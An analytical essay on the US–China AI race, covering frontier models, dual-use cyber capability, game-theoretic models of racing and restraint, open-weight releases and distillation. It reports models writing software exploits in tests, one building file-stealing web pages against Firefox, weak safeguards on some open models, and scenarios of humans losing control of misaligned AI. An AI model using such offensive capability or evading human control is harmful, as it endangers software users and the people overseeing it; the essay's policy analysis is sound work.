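# The US–China AI arms race: whether governance can restrain it, and how dual-use AI affects relations between the two countries

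## What the two countries are competing over

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and each government treats the other's progress as a threat to its own position. They compete to have the best general-purpose AI models and the chips to build and run them, and to be the first to use the models in their companies and armed forces. The competition is partly ordinary business and partly a struggle for national power, and the two are hard to separate because the same product serves both.

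### Frontier models and what goes into them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term describes a model's rank, not its design, so a model at the frontier in spring can be well behind by winter. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input (a question, a photograph, a folder of code) into an output. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

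Training sets the model's weights. The model first predicts what comes next throughout an enormous body of text and code, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In post-training, the model then attempts tasks such as fixing a program or answering a question about a company's accounts, and the software reinforces whatever led to success. Post-training has become a large part of the work. On its Kimi website, Moonshot describes its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the older K3 with far more post-training, run jointly across hundreds of subject areas.

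A developer needs chips, data, people and electricity to do this. Governments watch the chips most closely because they supply compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that 72% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. New capacity doubles roughly every nine months, so recent purchases add much more compute than older ones. Users in one country can rent chips in another, but a gap of about seven to one is still large, and American export controls on chips aim to preserve it.

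AI development also depends on data, skilled researchers and electricity. Developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) roughly tripled the amount of training data per active parameter each year from 2022 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Few researchers in either country know how to keep a large training run from failing. A large data centre can draw as much power as a small city.

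### Why the same model can repair and attack

A dual-use technology is useful for both civilian and military or harmful purposes. Many technologies are dual-use, but the overlap is unusually close in AI models because their beneficial and harmful uses draw on nearly the same skill.

A security flaw is a place where a program does something its programmers never intended. To find one, a person or a model has to read the code closely, guess where it might break, run it, watch what happens and try again. Programmers do the same to fix bugs. An attacker then writes an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to get into the machine, and coding models are built to write programs. A whole break-in also requires planning a long chain of steps across several tools, which customers pay models to do in office work.

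Developers have found that AI models can become skilled at cybersecurity without being trained for it. When Anthropic announced its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on such tasks, and the ability came from its training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

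While building K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's staff saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws climb steadily as post-training increased. They traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though those exercises seem to cast some doubt on that. Moonshot then removed the security material from both stages, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and tested the model with and without the change. Each version received the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to write an exploit that would run code of the attacker's choosing. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version, which Moonshot released, solved 81.0%. Since the model kept most of its hacking ability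 without the security material, that ability seems to come largely with being good at code.

Software companies publish security fixes before they reach every user, and a fix shows where the flaw was. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which Epoch AI's researchers gave such fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Working alone in a sealed test environment, the model built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, but failed against Chrome.

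The same ability also protects people. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, an effort to use the model to secure critical software. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that downloadable models let more organisations inspect their own code, including old systems that get little attention. Biology poses a similar problem, since an answer that helps a virology student may also help someone who wants to spread a disease. Developers differ in how much they restrict such answers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that safeguards on GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those on American models.

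### Where each country stands

The leading American models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

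China's leading models are open-weight, for reasons of business strategy as much as policy. They include Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM series and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. This openness affects every aspect of governance, because once a model's files have spread, its developer has much less power to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards.

Chinese models are close to the best American ones. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all at 53. Willison (2026) remarked in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had ranked so high against frontier models before. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 advanced the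 frontier again about two weeks later.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the gap between open and closed models is only a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States.

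The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that, as of October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with a score of 160. That put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

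The estimates of three months and six to seven months are compatible because Raschka's index covers general ability and Epoch AI's covers one field. They also cover different models, since Epoch AI published its comparison a week before K3.1 Pro appeared. Later comparisons may also diverge because Moonshot now holds back on purpose. The company says it does not want its open weights to advance the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

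It is less clear whether Chinese models are generally weaker at hacking than at other tasks, and the answer depends a good deal on the model. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that open models lag by four months overall suggests that they are. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which resembled GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall but Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. In July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported a study in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

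These figures exclude the companies' private models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. The actual gap between the two countries could therefore be larger or smaller than the public one.

### Who the actors are

In the United States, the White House sets policy and deals with Beijing. Before President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at a summit in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on a communication line for AI incidents in the preparatory meetings, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Commerce Department administers export controls on chips and houses CAISI.

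In China the Communist Party leadership under Xi sets the direction, and ministries and agencies turn it into rules. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy, and the Cyberspace Administration oversees AI services offered to the public. In October 2026 Beijing proposed to ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict AI tools for discovering software flaws, AsiaOne reports.

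Companies, rather than the two governments, build the frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do so on the US side, and Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek on the Chinese side. This fact underlies a long argument about what to call the contest.

### Whether it is an arms race

Scholars of international relations define an arms race as a peacetime competition in which states rapidly expand or improve their weapons, each in response to what the other has or may soon have. Standard examples are the naval build-up of Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union.

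AI fits the description of an arms race only in part. Private companies build most AI systems, and they do so to win customers. Anthropic competes with OpenAI at least as directly as with anyone in China. A general-purpose model is not a weapon, and most of its users will never use it for military purposes. A medical discovery in one country need not harm the other. Many scholars reject the label. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites half a dozen works that challenge it, including Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* and *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* by Stefka Schmid and colleagues.

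The case for calling the competition an arms race rests on dual use. If a model that repairs software can also be used to attack it, then a commercial lead is to some extent a military lead, whatever the company intended. Politicians and companies also talk as if they were in a race. Trump has said that what matters most in AI is beating China, and OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

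Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that officials and companies in both countries use the story of a race to present safety rules as a luxury. Their case against safety rules depends on a lasting lead, and Abiri doubts that leads in AI last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. The lags measured in late 2026 support that doubt for public models, but they cannot rule out a bigger lead in private ones.

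"Arms race" probably describes the governments better than the companies. The term is most misleading about how to stop the race. Britain or Germany could have slowed their naval race by ordering fewer battleships. A government that wants to slow AI has to restrain firms that are selling a popular product, and then persuade a rival government to restrain its own firms.

### "Super intelligence" and superintelligence

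A second term, "super intelligence" (SI), causes a different problem because official American usage now applies it to all AI, even a translation app on a phone. The White House announced after the September summit that the two sides would refer to AI by this name, which Berkowitz describes as Trump's new and preferred one for the technology.

"Superintelligence," written as one word, is an older and much narrower term than "Super Intelligence." It means AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, which nobody has built yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made this meaning familiar. The two terms are easy to confuse in diplomatic documents. The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" covers the risks and benefits of AI in general, rather than superintelligence in particular.

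### Kinds of restraint

Restraint here means any limit on developing, releasing or using AI that a country accepts, alone or by agreement. Governments and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to bring it about, and some of them work by pressure on a rival that has accepted nothing:

- Export controls: one state withholds chips, software or services from the other.
- Domestic rules: each state sets conditions for its own developers.
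- Government talks: officials exchange warnings and set up channels for incidents.
- Limits on military use: above all, keeping a human in charge of decisions to use force.
- Treaties with verification: states accept binding limits on AI development, and each has the means to check that the other is keeping them.
- Deterrence: a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project if it goes too far.

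## Why each side races, and when restraint would serve both

Every form of restraint faces the objection that a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If that is true, the United States and China will both race, even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when it is true. That depends largely on how dangerous the two governments believe the race to be.

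### A worked example

Suppose each country chooses once between racing and restraint, without knowing the other's choice. If both choose restraint, each gets a payoff of 5. If both race, neither gets ahead, and each again gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0.

Racing also creates a chance of disaster, such as humans losing control of a very capable AI. In a disaster, each country loses 100 points, no matter who caused it. The probability of disaster is p if both race, q if only one does, and zero if neither does. Each country subtracts the expected loss from its payoff, so a 4% chance of disaster takes off 4 points. The table gives one country's payoffs for three invented pairs of probabilities.

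| p and q | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | 5 | 8 | −2 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 12% and 8% | 5 | 2 | −8 | −7 | Copy the rival |
| 20% and 10% | 5 | 0 | −10 | −15 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

With chances of 4% and 2%, a country that races gets 8 instead of 5 if its rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of −2 if its rival races. So both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 5 if both restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

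With 12% and 8%, a country facing a restrained rival gets 2 by racing and 5 by holding back, while a country facing a racing rival gets −7 by racing and −8 by holding back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable once each side expects them. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The outcome depends on trust, but only a little is needed here, because a country does better on average by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-four chance that its rival will too.

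With risks of 20% and 10%, each country does better by showing restraint whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of game "No Conflict". The paper sorts AI risks by the game each resembles and classes capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. In the worked example, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only while the risk looks small.

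In the table, racing always gains a country 5 points before the risk is counted (10 instead of 5, or 5 instead of 0). Racing is therefore worthwhile only if the country's own decision to race adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If that chance is 8% when one country races and 12% when both do, a country adds 8 percentage points by racing alone but only 4 by joining a rival that is already racing. A government can think the race is terribly dangerous and still join it, because most of the danger exists whether or not it joins.

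Nobody knows the true probabilities, so each government acts on its own estimates. Suppose Washington puts them at 12% and 8%, while Beijing puts them at 4% and 2%. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, if it knows this, will race too. Evidence of danger may therefore fail to slow either side if it convinces only one government.

### When fear of disaster slows nobody

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, and competition pushes them to give up too much. The harm from a disaster in this model cannot exceed the value of winning, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Later models remove that limit, but their results conflict with one another.

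The bleakest of them is in Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan looks at the moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do, is almost ready. Each country must decide whether to deploy first or let its rival do so. Call the prize V, the investment I, the cost of disaster D and the probability that the system is safe π. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

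- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

With an investment of 1 and an 80% chance that the system is safe, each country will rush to deploy for any prize above 1.25. If a disaster would mean a loss of 20, deployment is worth the risk only for a prize above 6.25. If the loss would be 40, the prize must exceed 11.25, but the threshold for rushing stays at 1.25. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a worse war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

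The algebra is sound, but it relies on the strong assumption that if one country holds back, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of safety. In the worked example, a country's own racing would therefore add nothing to the danger. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which countries choose before the race begins. In their model, cooperation becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's assumption seems most plausible in the last weeks before deployment, and much less so years earlier, when one side's restraint could still slow the other.

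Sharing the prize would remove much of the incentive to rush. With the figures above and a disaster loss of 20, the winner would wait until the best time for both countries combined only if the loser were guaranteed at least 44% of the prize. Tan also proposes requiring the deployer to put up a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it skipped an independent safety check, but it is hard to see who would hold the money when the rivals are two great powers.

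### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by assuming that restraint reduces the danger. In their model, each of two states either races to superintelligence or pauses. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, but a state that pauses can still win, and does so safely. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and measure the harm of a catastrophe in multiples of it.

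When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race and both are fairly confident that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give the same three situations as in the worked example. Both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does best by copying the other. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 5.9.

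These thresholds look low for a disaster that might include human extinction, so the model seems to support a moratorium. But governments act on how bad they think the disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see it as worse, citing open letters by researchers, the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 on, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity. This is fair evidence about scientists and the American public, but weak evidence about what Trump or Xi believes, and very little of it comes from China. The 15% is also the authors' judgment, based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

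### Restraint between rivals that can respond

Real rivals watch each other and keep adjusting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this behavior with two AI firms, and they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change how fast it develops AI at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's AI advances. Whenever the leading firm's AI is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits.

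The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full racing speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit falls as its rival's capability grows. The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up if both slow to the pace of safety. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up if it slows down alone. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. If it is above 1, they can sustain restraint but not a permanent race. In between, they can sustain either, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

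Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down and its rival does the same after catching up, both end up permanently safe. If the rival never stops racing, slowing down for a while earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would rather end the race.

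Restraint is easier when safety research moves faster and firms are more patient, and harder when it starts late. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime.

### How much difference racing might make

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the incentive to race for three competing laboratories in one country. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, researching safety and making its AI more capable. Going faster improves a laboratory's odds of winning the market, while the other two bear most of the added danger.

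If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. That rule nearly stops capability research, cutting its share of compute from 50% to 0.06%, and it is hard to imagine a government imposing it. A rule limited to delaying the finish by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

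Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories in the model choose that speed. The figures are therefore not a forecast. The model adds a comparison between racing and following the rule. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the rule lowers it to about 4%.

Even the direction of the effect depends on safety research. Gan assumes that safety knowledge accumulates each month and protects all later systems. Without that accumulation, a slower pace only adds months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. People who expect extra time to produce little useful safety research therefore have a coherent reason to doubt the value of a pause.

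One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all. In the model, if one of the three laboratories cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the rule. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 does not slow the race in the model, because it does not limit any company's speed. The numbers do not carry over to countries, which compete for power as well as customers, but the reason one party's restraint achieves less than a common rule also applies to them.

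### The case for keeping a lead

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead accept that AI is dangerous. They argue that AGI is feasible soon, that another country is racing or will race, and that whoever controls AGI first may be able to dominate everyone else, so it matters enormously who gets there first. This summary of their argument comes from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

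The worked example leaves out this fear because it gives the loser 0. Suppose instead that living under the winner is worth −20. With disaster chances of 12% and 8%, a country that restrains while its rival races now gets −28, against −7 if it races too. Restraint is now the better choice only if the country is more than 87.5% sure that its rival will also restrain, up from 25%. Even at 20% and 10%, restraint is no longer the better choice against a rival that races. For someone who sees a Chinese victory as permanent dictatorship, racing can therefore be rational even when the risk of disaster is quite high.

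A lead may also let a country be more cautious. A country that is a year ahead can spend an extra month on tests and stay ahead, whereas in a close race that delay could put it behind. Two models support this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sometimes stops and waits. In Tan's, a country that can verify that its rival is far from ready can wait until deployment makes sense apart from the race.

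Supporters add that slowing down early may waste time. Safety researchers need to study powerful models, because findings from weak ones may not carry over. Powerful models can also do some of the research. Slowing down would also delay medical advances and economic growth.

After the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among its priorities. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as Semafor reported. By September he was calling for the industry to slow capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. These positions are compatible if the lead lets democracies slow down without falling behind.

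### Why a lead may not deliver safety

A lead improves safety only if it is long enough and the leader uses it to slow down. On general tests, the public American lead was only about three months in early December 2026. In Gan's model, a full year of delay still leaves a 47% risk, and a three-month delay would presumably reduce the risk much less.

It is also hard to use a lead to slow down, because a government that has told its voters and companies that survival depends on winning will find it awkward to order a pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of checking whether a system is dangerous, which helps little if nobody can stop development when it is. Racing also leaves less time for research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability.

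Beijing can make the same argument about Washington. If superintelligence would let China dominate the United States, it would also let the United States dominate China, so both countries should count the −20. Tan describes a related problem for people who trust their own safety work more than their rival's. In the example with an investment of 1 and a disaster scored at −20, suppose a country believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. Deploying first then looks worth an extra 2 points just because it stops the rival from doing so. The country would deploy first even if winning brought no other benefit, and the more it feared disaster, the more it would hurry. Both countries can reason this way, but at least one must be wrong to think its system is safer.

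It is also uncertain whether the winner could dominate anyone. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's models, yet give little advantage over one that is slightly behind. A wide gap is hard to keep because rivals could steal the leader's model weights or catch up through distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies had reached about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding attacks by the best-resourced states. A rival that feared defeat might also turn to sabotage. A leader whose AI rapidly improves itself could pull far ahead, but that is also when people are most likely to lose control of it.

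*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. In Roussel and colleagues' summary of the argument, racing maximises the threats a state most needs to avoid, war between great powers and loss of control of AI, so the two countries face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The more decisive the advantage from superintelligence, the stronger the losing side's motive to attack before its rival gains it.

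Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin their own version with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both refrain from racing and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because domination is doubtful. With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival refrains, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, getting 1 instead of 0. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their claim that a country that refrains makes its rival much less likely to race.

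The evidence for that claim is thin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no public sign that China was pursuing a race to AGI. If he was right, the United States could create the rival it fears by racing. But in the same year, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. China's strong models of 2026 don't show whether the Chinese government has decided to race for superintelligence, or whether American restraint would affect that decision.

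### What two-player models leave out

Firms within each country also race each other, so neither country acts as a single player. In the main version of Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would leave the race between firms in place unless it also bound them.

Firms also have reasons to cut corners that are unrelated to foreign competition. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI keeps making work cheaper, while people's capacity to check that work hardly grows. A firm that deploys unchecked systems keeps the gains and spreads the risk to everyone else. Politicians also have their own interests, and Roussel and colleagues concede that an American party trying to keep the presidency may make choices that go against the country's long-term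 interest.

The country that is behind may be harder to persuade to pause than the one that is ahead. Suppose one state would have a 90% chance of winning if both moved at the same speed. In Roussel and colleagues' model, under the same assumptions as before, that state is willing to pause alone once the harm from a catastrophe would be about equal to the value of victory. The state behind keeps racing until the harm would be about 3.7 times that, because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. A wider American lead could therefore make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less so.

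Hidden progress may matter most, since laboratories keep their strongest models private. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before each firm can see what the other has built. A firm that secretly breaks an understanding to hold back can use the delay to build a lead that its rival may never close. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough.

*Racing to the precipice* seems to contradict this, because in its model knowing more about a rival's progress can raise the danger. The results differ because the players have different options once they learn about a rival. The developers in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose their level of safety once, so news of a close race tempts them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating by racing too, and the prospect of that response helps deter it. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race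 while both sides are far from the finish but to make it more dangerous near the end, when a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat.

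## How the race puts capable models into more hands

The game theory of the race covers only the competitors, but their AI models also reach other people, including non-state actors, which are people or groups that act for no government, such as criminal gangs and terrorist networks. Writers in both countries fear that the rivalry helps these actors do harm by leading companies to release capable models, or lose control of them, earlier than they otherwise would. On this view, the models have safeguards that are weak or that users can remove, so people who already wanted to do harm can do more of it.

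The argument can fail at any step. A company might have published its model even without a rival abroad. A published model might refuse to help a terrorist, and a terrorist it did help might still lack a laboratory. The role of competition also depends on how a model spreads. Its developer may publish the weights, a rival may train another model on its answers, a thief may copy it, or the developer may sell it cheaply with poor safeguards.

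### Publishing weights to win users

Chinese companies publish model weights far more readily than American ones. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) counts 337 Chinese open models by 2025, up from 32 in 2022. The American total was larger but grew more slowly, from 213 to 622. Developers seem to prefer the Chinese models. In August 2025 these overtook American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. By the end of the year, users had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

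Luong describes two loops through which China gains from publishing its models. In the first, a company publishes a model, outsiders adapt it, rival laboratories borrow from it, and everyone's next model improves. In the second, cheap models go into factories, warehouses and robots, where they generate data that nobody can collect from the internet. Developers then use that data to build better models for factories. The second loop needs few advanced chips, so American export controls have little effect on it. Openness may also let China set technical standards. If developers around the world start from Chinese models, Chinese companies will shape the data formats and security features of much foreign software.

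Part of this comes from the rivalry. Luong describes a government that came late to the field, was short of compute and wanted AI to spread through the economy without depending on foreign software. Some provinces have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half, and the authorities also subsidise the use of models. But Luong leaves unresolved whether China prefers openness or has merely adapted to a chip shortage.

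Commercial motives may explain China's open models as much as rivalry with the United States does. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes how Chinese companies hope to earn money from models they give away. Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business, and a company that adopts its Qwen models may then rent its computers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud, so they look for clients who want help running a model on machines the clients own or rent. Researchers also publish to win a reputation abroad. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but competition inside China led the company to publish its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after open rivals had become popular.

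The state also seems to have played a smaller role than it first appears. As far as Meinhardt and colleagues can tell, DeepSeek had little or no direct state support when it made its breakthrough, and the premier, Li Qiang, invited its founder to a high-level meeting only after the company had become famous. Chinese companies would probably publish many models even if relations with Washington were friendly. The rivalry gives them more reason to do so, because a chip shortage makes it harder to compete on model size alone and the government likes to contrast Chinese openness with American restrictions.

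The rivalry has pushed American companies both towards and away from open models. After DeepSeek's success, OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that year treated open models as a way to stay ahead. Meta, long the main American champion of open weights, moved towards keeping its best models closed. According to Luong, one reason was the worry that Chinese laboratories had used Meta's Llama models to speed up their own work. Competition therefore does not always spread models, because a company that thinks its rivals gain most from its openness has a reason to stop releasing them.

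### Kimi K3 and the limits of Beijing's enthusiasm

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Wire China reported that within a day it had become the first Chinese model to top a popular leaderboard for front-end coding, replacing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The next day Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that there was a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open source, and he also warned about how AI was advancing.

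Moonshot at first offered K3 only as a service, then published the weights on 27 July, allowing anyone with enough hardware to run it. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested the hosted version in a simulated 32-step cyberattack. K3 completed 17 steps on average, well behind the 28.5 averaged by the most capable closed American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits.

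Beijing's support for open weights may have limits. Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that a serious accident or a threat to national security could lead the government to restrict open models quickly. Ten months later, the government proposed to ban the export of AI technology for generating malware, and Moonshot, which had published K3 with little visible hesitation, removed security material from the training of K3.1 Pro. Neither step ended the policy of openness, but both suggest that people in China see the danger of making such capabilities available to anyone. Moonshot's decision also suggests that a company can respond to that danger while still racing.

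### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can distill a model without having its weights. The developer sends questions to a strong model, called the teacher, keeps the good answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a Qwen model.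 A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers get repeated use out of one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

The governments' dispute over distillation concerns its scale and whether it is permitted. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. After K3 came out, the administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser,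 defending "legitimate" distillation and open models while condemning large-scale covert copying.

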